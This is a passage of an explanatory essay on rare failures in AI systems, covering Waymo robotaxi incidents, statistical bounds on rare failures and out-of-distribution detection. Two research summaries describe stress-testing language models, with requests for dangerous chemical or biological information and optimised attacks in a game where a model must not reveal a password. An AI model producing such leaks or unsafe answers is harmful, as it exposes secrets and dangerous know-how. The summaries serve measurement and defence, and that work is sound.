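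The problem recurred in the autumn. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that a Waymo car drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

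The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries related to this problem and was still working on a remedy. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating its cars to address this problem on 6 November.

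These freeway failures are the clearest case of a shift caused by expansion. The roads hadn't changed, but Waymo changed its operational design domain by sending its cars onto freeways. There, a car has to handle ramp closures and lane changes at high speed, with less time to get help. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026), Andrew Hawkins of The Verge points to the delay in contacting remote staff. At 70 mph, a car that waits ten seconds for an answer travels more than 300 metres.

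The company could still have foreseen the problem, since road works are an ordinary part of freeway driving. The entries were also correlated. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days, probably because if one car misreads a closed ramp, every other car on that route may do the same until someone intervenes.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo operated part of its Bay Area fleet of more than 800 cars, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

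Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes requested a remote worker's confirmation that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout also caused a spike in confirmation requests, the staff fell behind, and cars waited in streets that were already congested.

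This can happen even if each car behaves as it would in a small power cut. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If 100 cars each send a request at a different time of day, every car gets an answer almost immediately. If all 100 send one in the same minute, the last car waits about ten minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection. Traffic then backs up behind it, which may delay cars that needed no help.

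Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) published the text messages that Mayor Daniel Lurie exchanged that day with Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 4 p.m. Waymo told a newspaper that it was still operating and monitoring the situation. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie wrote to Mawakana that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but Lurie kept sending locations of stopped cars. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana replied that those locations were clear, and she later confirmed that all the cars had pulled over or were returning to base.

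The magazine Fast Company later reviewed documents from the city. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of that review, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. Ordinary gridlock may explain some of the long stops, but the failures clearly extended beyond a few intersections.

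The failure was correlated because hundreds of cars depended on the same staff, and one event made many of them need help at once. Testing a single car at a dark signal would not have revealed the problem. Waiting for confirmation is cautious for one car, but this safeguard caused part of the harm because many cars waiting together can block a city. Waymo said it had introduced these checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

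The blackout was not a black swan in Taleb's sense, because earlier warnings meant it was not an outlier, and its impact was serious but not extreme. It surprised many people, and Waymo called its scale a "unique challenge", but the company already had a rule for dark signals and had dealt with smaller outages. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by automated vehicles. A federal advisory committee had also recommended emergency planning in late 2024.

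A larger disaster could be much worse. Smith notes that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received remote help. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

Waymo planned to give its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark signals with less help. That should reduce the number of requests for help in another blackout, but many cars could still stop together for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of battery power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.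 Traffic lights were not the main problem this time. The cars were caught in the same traffic jam, after an event whose date was known in advance.

### Repairable gaps or recurring failures?

Waymo presents its recalls as a normal part of improving the technology. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a company spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps" as Waymo moves into more complex settings. There is a good case for this view. Waymo's cars had an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and the company reported no injuries from the school bus defect, the San Antonio flood or the closed freeway lanes. It can also update thousands of cars within weeks, faster than any city could retrain all its human drivers.

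The opposing argument is that each repair may cover too little. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that driverless cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency services and create other new problems. According to the summary of Fast Company's review, San Francisco's city government now considers the cars good in ordinary conditions but prone to failure in unusual ones.

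The federal filings suggest why repairs might not generalise. In the school bus and flood cases, and perhaps in some of the freeway cases, the car detected the hazard but gave it too little priority. Waymo's remedy for the school bus defect gave waiting for the bus priority over staying out of its way. The June remedy raised the priority of construction zones relative to other freeway hazards. If engineers have to rank considerations two at a time, 20 considerations make 190 pairs, and correcting two or three pairs is little evidence that the rest are ranked correctly.

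The June software also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and police can hold back traffic anywhere. A human driver can usually apply one broad rule, that a temporary instruction from an officer, sign or row of cones overrides the normal rules of the road. The failures with stop arms, closed ramps, cones and police officers suggest that Waymo's software does not apply that rule reliably.

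The June repair may still have helped, even though cars entered construction zones again afterward. The filings give the number of incidents but not the number of freeway miles driven. If cars entered construction zones 13 times in one million freeway miles before the repair and 4 times in the next four million, the rate would have fallen by 92%. The public also hears about the officer a car ignored but not about the thousands of officers other cars may have obeyed. Waymo has the data to calculate these rates and could settle much of the argument by publishing them.

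Present evidence supports the favourable view of ordinary driving on city streets, where two different methods showed large reductions in crashes. The less favourable view has more support for temporary instructions, because similar failures occurred after both the school bus repairs and the freeway repairs. The blackout and the fireworks traffic raise a separate problem, which better driving by each car would only partly solve. None of the cases was a black swan, so Waymo could have tested for all of them in some form.

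Waymo is still expanding. California's freeway ban remained in force in late November, but at the start of December Waymo opened its city-street service to teenagers in six more cities, including San Antonio. Its most northerly service area is now Denver, but its crash comparison comes from cities with almost no snow. Snowstorms in Denver are predictable, so Waymo could not reasonably call one a black swan. A storm there would be a distribution shift caused by the company's expansion, and it could make many cars fail at once.

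## Can testing show that rare failures are rare enough?

Rare failures take an enormous number of tests to measure. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, for example, are still too few to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. A system that never fails in testing could still fail thousands of times in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and testers run n independent tests. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a run of 1,000 clean tests would be almost impossible, so testers who get one can rule that rate out. To find the highest rate they can't rule out, they look for the p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

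(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, based on the formula 3/n for n tests. A system used a million times aday could then fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would require 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure during testing raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

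The true failure rate may be far below the limit. But the limit can also be too low if the tests are not independent. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 questions in 20 wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests, for which the limit is 6%.

### "Driving to Safety"

*Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

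Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, and regulators may want to know more than whether a fleet is as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many miles of driving Kalra and Paddock calculated it would take to answer these harder questions.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
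| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A bigger difference takes fewer miles to detect.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, the software researcher Derek Jones (2025) called the report's estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need 14 years. He is right about a large commercial fleet, but those cars would already be on the road with passengers in them. Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer can prove before release, and concluded that test driving alone can't prove enough. They recommended adding simulations and pilot studies, and accepted that some uncertainty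 would remain even then.

### Software and roads that keep changing

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same. In the same discussion, the engineer Philip Koopman (2025) pointed out that every software update or change in a car's surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. For example, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses after an update in August 2025, and none of the miles driven before that update could have revealed the defect. Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be too strict, since many updates change only a small part of the software. But a company that counts those miles in full has to explain why the new version can't be worse.

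Miles in different conditions aren't interchangeable either. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that pooling them can make a prediction too optimistic. Suppose a fleet drives 90 million miles on city streets and 10 million on freeways without a death. While it keeps to that mix, the upper limit on its death rate is 3 per 100 million miles. But 10 million freeway miles without a death can't rule out a freeway rate of 30 per 100 million. If the company moves half its driving to freeways, the upper limit rises to 15 per 100 million, even with no deaths on record.

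Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones was answering, agreed that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a company's safety claim needs more miles than it has driven, even when every mile counts in full, the mileage can't support the claim.

Strigini also objects that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone, because engineers have other reasons to trust or distrust it. Suppose an assessor thinks a system fails either once in a million uses or once in a thousand. If design reviews have made her 90% sure of the lower rate, 1,000 tests without a failure raise her confidence to 96%. If she starts at 50%, the same tests raise it to only 73%. Good engineering evidence can reduce the number of tests a company needs, but the conclusion then depends on that evidence being sound.

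### Estimating what testers have not seen

Testers can also use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the fraction of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

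Suppose a company runs a coding agent through 1,000 sessions, and 60 fail. The agent edits the wrong file in 30 sessions and skips a required check in 18. The other 12 each fail in a way that no other session does. The estimated chance that the next session will fail in a new way is then 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

Any of the 1,000 sessions could have come last. If a session's kind of failure occurred only once, it would have been new to testers who had seen the other 999. Twelve sessions had such a failure, so about 1.2% of future sessions should also produce a new kind. If the company fixes all 14 kinds of failure it has seen, its failure rate should fall from 6% to about 1.2%. At a million sessions a day, that leaves about 12,000 daily failures of kinds that never came up in testing.

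Developers rarely decide in advance how many sessions to run. If they check the estimate after every session and stop as soon as it looks low, they tend to stop during a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit that stays valid however often developers check.

Their method uses a series of bets to test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is still 1% or more. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. In a simple version, every session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and every session with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the chance really is at least 1%, the game is at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. After 302 sessions with nothing new, the money passes $20 and the developer can stop testing. The exact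 form of the rule of three needs 299 clean tests for the same limit, but it lets the developer check the results only once, at the end.

The real algorithm averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so one early failure doesn't ruin the gambler. On records of people using coding agents, it gave a tighter limit than a standard Good-Turing calculation, even one that is valid only if the results are checked once. Li and colleagues also explain that no fixed number of tests can be enough for every system, because the unseen failures may be spread over so many rare kinds that more testing hardly lowers the chance of meeting a new one.

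### Koopman's heavy tail of surprises

Koopman has argued since 2018 that driverless cars may have this problem. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The table shows what happens if engineers test each car for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they see.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
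| Frequency of each kind | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The engineers test both cars equally and make ten times as many repairs to car 2, but car 2 barely improves. They can tell the two cars apart with a Good-Turing estimate. On car 2, about 990 kinds of surprise will have occurred exactly once, so the engineers should expect about 990 new kinds in the next billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles. On car 1, probably no kind will have occurred exactly once.

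There can be so many kinds because ordinary things combine. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Just 50 ordinary features of a street give 19,600 possible combinations of three.

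Koopman's example assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise. But one fix might remove thousands if the model learns a general rule from it, just as extra training helped the robot policy π0.5 handle obstacles in tasks it had not practised. Koopman replies that retraining may fail even on the case it was meant to fix. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

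In his two-car example, all surprises are also equally common. In practice, some kinds are much more common than others, so early fixes prevent many failures and later ones prevent fewer. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes shows that a company can do better than human drivers without catching every rare case, although remote staff help with some of them. Koopman accepts that catching every case was never the goal, but thinks that catching enough of them is "easily a decade away", if companies can do it at all.

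### Forecasting the worst case for a language model

A count of failures leaves out near misses. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets one safe answer may still have a small chance of producing an unsafe one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for every prompt in a test set, then use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

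They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above the score) ≈ a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. In the table's invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts.

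| Number of prompts | Chance of failure on the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures, but the forecast for a wider release includes a prompt that fails about once in 60 attempts.

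Small chances also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an unsafe answer, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

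With a factor-of-ten error in either direction, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Some forecasts were much further off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method is therefore more useful for warning a developer that a problem is likely to appear than for certifying that it won't.

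### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a setting where the forecast was too low for every model they tried. They gave eleven open-weight models real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

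The forecast error has several sources. The ten or so highest scores vary by chance from one test set to another. The tail may also curve instead of following a straight line. The test set may also lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in use, and no method can forecast the scores of such prompts from common ones that behave differently.

Their remedy is to repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the fit set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training could reduce the error by making the model more dangerous in a predictable way. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leaked secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore block the parts of each training step that would raise a prompt's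 risk score.

They tested this on a game in which a model must not reveal a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a set of 44 prompts used for fitting had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Their training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself shrank by a factor of roughly 8. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a simple navigation task with rare traps, their method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, or roughly 4 for the error itself, which was about the same as ordinary training on the task.

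When the fit set contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set contained the others, the original model's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of 59, almost as much as training without the mismatch did. But this training required samples of the deployment prompts, and a developer who has those already knows what the shift looks like.

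Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. For example, if one in 100,000 prompts were of a new kind, the overall distribution would hardly change, but a million prompts would include about ten of the new kind.

The largest model trained with this approach had 8 billion parameters, so it has not been tested on large commercial models. Training against a risk score can also make that score less informative. The score in the password game covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked more than 8,000 longer replies from each trained model and found no leaks, whereas the original model had leaked the password in 388.

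### What simulation and stress tests add

Most random tests cover easy cases. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another, where only certain combinations of speed and distance lead to a collision if the car in front brakes suddenly. In a simulator, testers can concentrate on those combinations and then correct for how rare they are.

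Suppose a dangerous situation arises on one trip in 100,000, and a simulated car crashes in 20 of 1,000 tests of that situation. The situation would then cause a crash on 0.02 × 1/100,000 of trips, or one in 5 million. By the rule of three, testers would need 15 million crash-free random trips to show that the rate is no higher than that. Testing the situation in simulation takes far fewer runs, but testers must know how often the situation arises to calculate the rate, so they can't use this method to estimate the crash rate from situations that nobody has listed.

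*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares random drives and stress tests as ways of finding defects. If each test has a chance d of revealing a defect, the probability that n tests all miss it is (1 − d)ⁿ. For a defect that affects one ordinary drive in 10,000, 1,000 random drives have a 90% chance of missing it. If a stress test has a 1% chance of revealing the same defect, 1,000 stress tests will almost certainly find it. But if none of the stress-test scenarios can trigger the defect, d is zero and running more of them won't find it.

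Finding more defects doesn't always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Fixing hundreds of these could improve safety less than fixing one fault that causes frequent failures. A system can also pass every scenario on a list and still have an unknown crash rate, because the list doesn't show how often each scenario occurs.

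If developers repeat the same simulations after each repair, a system that passes them is free only of the defects those simulations can find. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe this problem as the "pesticide paradox". Developers can reduce it by hiding some scenarios from the engineers who make the repairs, but someone still has to think of those scenarios.

A simulator may also differ from the road. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%). An improved simulator gives a rate of 2.83% over 50,000 runs, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. But the testers can show only that the simulator's rate is within two percentage points of the real one, so the real rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 real scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%. In this example, the simulated runs add almost nothing to the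 estimate of the real rate, though they may still help engineers find defects.

### Events outside the sample

The rule of three, Good-Turing and the tail forecasts all treat future cases as draws from the same distribution as the tests, or from one that differs from it in a known way. Under that assumption, they can put an upper bound on how often rare failures occur, and Good-Turing can cover kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. They can't bound the probability of a black swan that comes from a change in the world.

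Suppose a hospital had counted the diseases in a million chest X-rays from 2018 and found 20 that appeared only once. Good-Turing would have given a 1 in 50,000 chance that the next image showed a disease missing from the collection. That estimate could have been accurate in 2018 but useless in 2020, because Covid-19 had appeared in the meantime. Even a collection ten times as large from 2018 would not have included it.

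Jones and colleagues suggest repeating their forecast during deployment, so that new kinds of prompt enter the sample as they appear. This should help when use changes gradually, but it will not help much when the first new case is already a disaster.

To limit average harm, a company needs to know how bad a failure could be as well as how often failures happen. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a company whose worst possible failure costs $1,000 can be fairly confident that its average loss is below $3 per use. If the company can't say how much the worst failure could cost, even a million tests without a failure put no limit on its average loss.

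## Can a model tell when an input is unlike its training data?

Software can often detect an input that is very different from a model's training data, such as random noise. It does much worse on new things that closely resemble familiar ones, and no known method works for every kind of novelty. If the correct answers change while the inputs look the same, the change cannot be detected from the inputs alone.

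### Confidence thresholds

An image classifier gives each category a raw score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

A classifier's softmax function turns raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The highest probability is the model's confidence, and the simplest detector rejects any input whose confidence falls below a threshold. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this method on images, text and speech. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

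"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" found that a model's confidence is misleading if taken literally. A network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%. But it was usually even more confident about digits it classified correctly, so its confidence could be used to tell them from noise with an AUC of 0.90. Using confidence to detect unfamiliar data worked less well when the new data resembled the old. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, had an AUC of 0.80 for telling news from tweets but only 0.61 for telling news from blogs.

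Softmax also discards information because it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of 1, −2 and −3 give the same 93.6% confidence as 5, 2 and 1, even though the lower scores mean the image matches every category less well. Some detectors therefore use the highest raw score instead.

Neither a softmax detector nor one that uses the highest raw score is always better. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors on 17 image collections, using models like CLIP. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many novel ones it also accepted. On a collection of bird photographs, the softmax detector accepted 23% of novel images, while the raw-score detector accepted only 2%. The softmax detector did better on ImageNet. Every detector accepted more than 80% of novel images on at least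 one collection, so a developer can't safely choose a detector by its average score on a benchmark.

De la Jara and colleagues then combined the signals, accepting an image only if it looked normal on every one. With the softmax detector, this lowered the average share of novel images accepted from 42.6% to 30.5%.

### Distance in the model's internal features

Before a network calculates its scores, it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A detector can measure how far a new image's features, f, lie from the average features, μ, of the nearest category. The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

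d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Σ describes how features vary across the training images. Suppose two unrelated features average 10 and 5, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image with values of 12 and 7 is two units from both averages, but its squared distance is d² = (2/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 17, and 16 of the 17 come from the second feature. Related methods estimate the probability density of the features and reject images whose features fall where training images were rare.

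*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduced an especially hard test for such detectors, using 655 ImageNet test images that are mislabelled because the right label is not among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One shows a fish, the Denison barb, labelled as an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers, again accepting 95% of familiar images. The best combination still accepted 64.4% of the novel ones. The table shows how much the result depends on which novel images are used, with the same classifier throughout.

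| Source of novel images | Novel images accepted by the best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a collection checked for familiar categories | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, also checked | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic in one respect, because the researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results. But the new test consists of images that had already misled human labellers, so most novelty should be easier to detect.

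Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models like CLIP with an added list of names for things outside the 1,000 categories. The detector rejects an image if it matches those names better than the familiar ones. At best, it accepted about 51% of novel images when a language model generated the added names, and 6.0% when the list contained the correct names of the novel objects. The model's features could therefore separate nearly all the images, but only when someone supplied the right names, which requires knowing in advance what the novel objects will be.

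Tests of detectors can be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that seemed worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.326, but the supposedly novel class had been in the training data. When the researchers left that class out, the AUC was 0.911.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why detectors miss some novelty. It holds that a detector based on the highest raw score works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network trained on cars and birds may have features for wheels and wings, but its training does not require a feature for something it never saw. In one experiment, images from six familiar categories strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from novel categories strongly activated about six.

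If a detector judges novelty by the absence of familiar features, a familiar object that is partly hidden should look novel. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring familiar objects in photographs, and the detector's AUC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to guessing. Missing a new object is more dangerous. If a car's camera captures an ordinary cyclist beside a Onewheel, the detector may miss the Onewheel because the cyclist activates the usual features and keeps the familiarity score high. Scoring each object separately would help, provided the software first detects that there is a second object.

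A novel object can also share most of its features with a familiar one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it the "familiarity trap" when a model confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one from its training data.

Training on more varied data helps a network detect unfamiliar inputs, because it learns more features whose absence can mark an input as novel. When Dietterich and Guyer added 80 other categories to the training data for a ten-category classifier, its AUC for detecting novel images rose from 0.757 to 0.886.

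Their prediction that the highest raw score would beat the Mahalanobis distance has held up less well. It did so easily in their own tests, by 0.883 to 0.597 on one collection, but Rozumnyi and colleagues got their best results on six of eight classifiers with improved versions of the Mahalanobis distance. Newer networks may have features that represent novel objects better, though evidently not well enough to identify most of the difficult ones.

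### Limits in theory

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their 2022 work on whether an algorithm can learn to detect novelty at all. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, A, meets this condition for every mixture, D, of familiar and novel inputs under consideration:

E[R_D(A(S))] − min over rules h of R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

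Given enough familiar training examples, the algorithm must find a rule whose average penalty for errors is as close as desired to that of the best rule the model can express. This must hold for any kind of novel input.

Fang and colleagues prove that a model cannot, in general, tell when an input is unlike its training data. For example, suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray could be either a harmless variation missing from the training images or a sign of a new disease. The training set is the same in both cases, so the algorithm learns the same rule, which will either miss the disease or reject the harmless variation.

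Detection can remain impossible even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible images is extremely large. The theory is more encouraging when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style, which fits the experimental results. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

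Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. They turn several of the negative results into positive ones by letting the amount of data needed vary from case to case, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all cases. This improves the theory, but a developer who doesn't know what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect may not know how much data is enough.

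### False alarms when novelty is rare

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and the detector catches 95% of novel inputs but also flags 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar inputs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct.

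The table compares this detector with one that catches 35.6% of novel inputs, the same share as the best combination on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Both detectors flag 5% of familiar inputs.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Alarms that are right, 95% caught | Alarms that are right, 35.6% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.7% |

If 1 input in 1,000 is novel, the first detector would have to lower its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%, without missing more novel inputs, for half its alarms to be right.

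AUC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common novel inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are right. Two of their detectors each had an AUC of 0.95. On the precision-based measure, one scored 97% in a test where 67% of the inputs were novel, while the other scored 60% in a test where only 11% were novel. In many deployments, novel inputs would be much rarer than in either test.

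### Abstention

A system can use the same kind of score, s, to decide whether to answer. If it answers only when s is at least t, two quantities describe the result:

coverage = P(s ≥ t)

selective error = P(wrong answer | s ≥ t)

Raising the threshold usually reduces errors, but it also reduces the number of answers. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for an AI agent that chose the right software tool 83% of the time. The agent could act on every request when the study required statistical proof that at least 70% of its accepted choices were right. At a target of 80%, it could act on 79% of requests on average, and at 90%, on only 17%.

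Proving that a system's error rate is below a limit takes labelled data. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of the cases it answers, and a test must show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 10%. The test needs 179 labelled answers for the system to have an 80% chance of passing. Testing 50 groups of users separately takes 450 answers per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%.

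Abstention works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. In *From Benchmark to Deployment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify types of fabric from photographs. It was 85.5% accurate on an ordinary test but only 58.0% on images from an archive, which had different framing and often showed a ruler. The two tests covered different sets of fabrics, so the change in photographs may not explain the whole difference. The network's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. If 95% of automatically accepted answers had to be right, only 1.6% of the archive images could be accepted without a human check.

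Retraining with more variation in scale and framing raised accuracy by 5.3 points and the share of acceptable images to 7.4%. Li and colleagues then averaged the network's predictions over three central crops of each image. By their estimate, the two changes together raised accuracy by 13.5 points, and the acceptable share rose to 32.7%. These simple measures helped a lot, but people would still have to check about two thirds of the images.

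### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a threshold to choose a set of answers instead of a single one. The method mathematically guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

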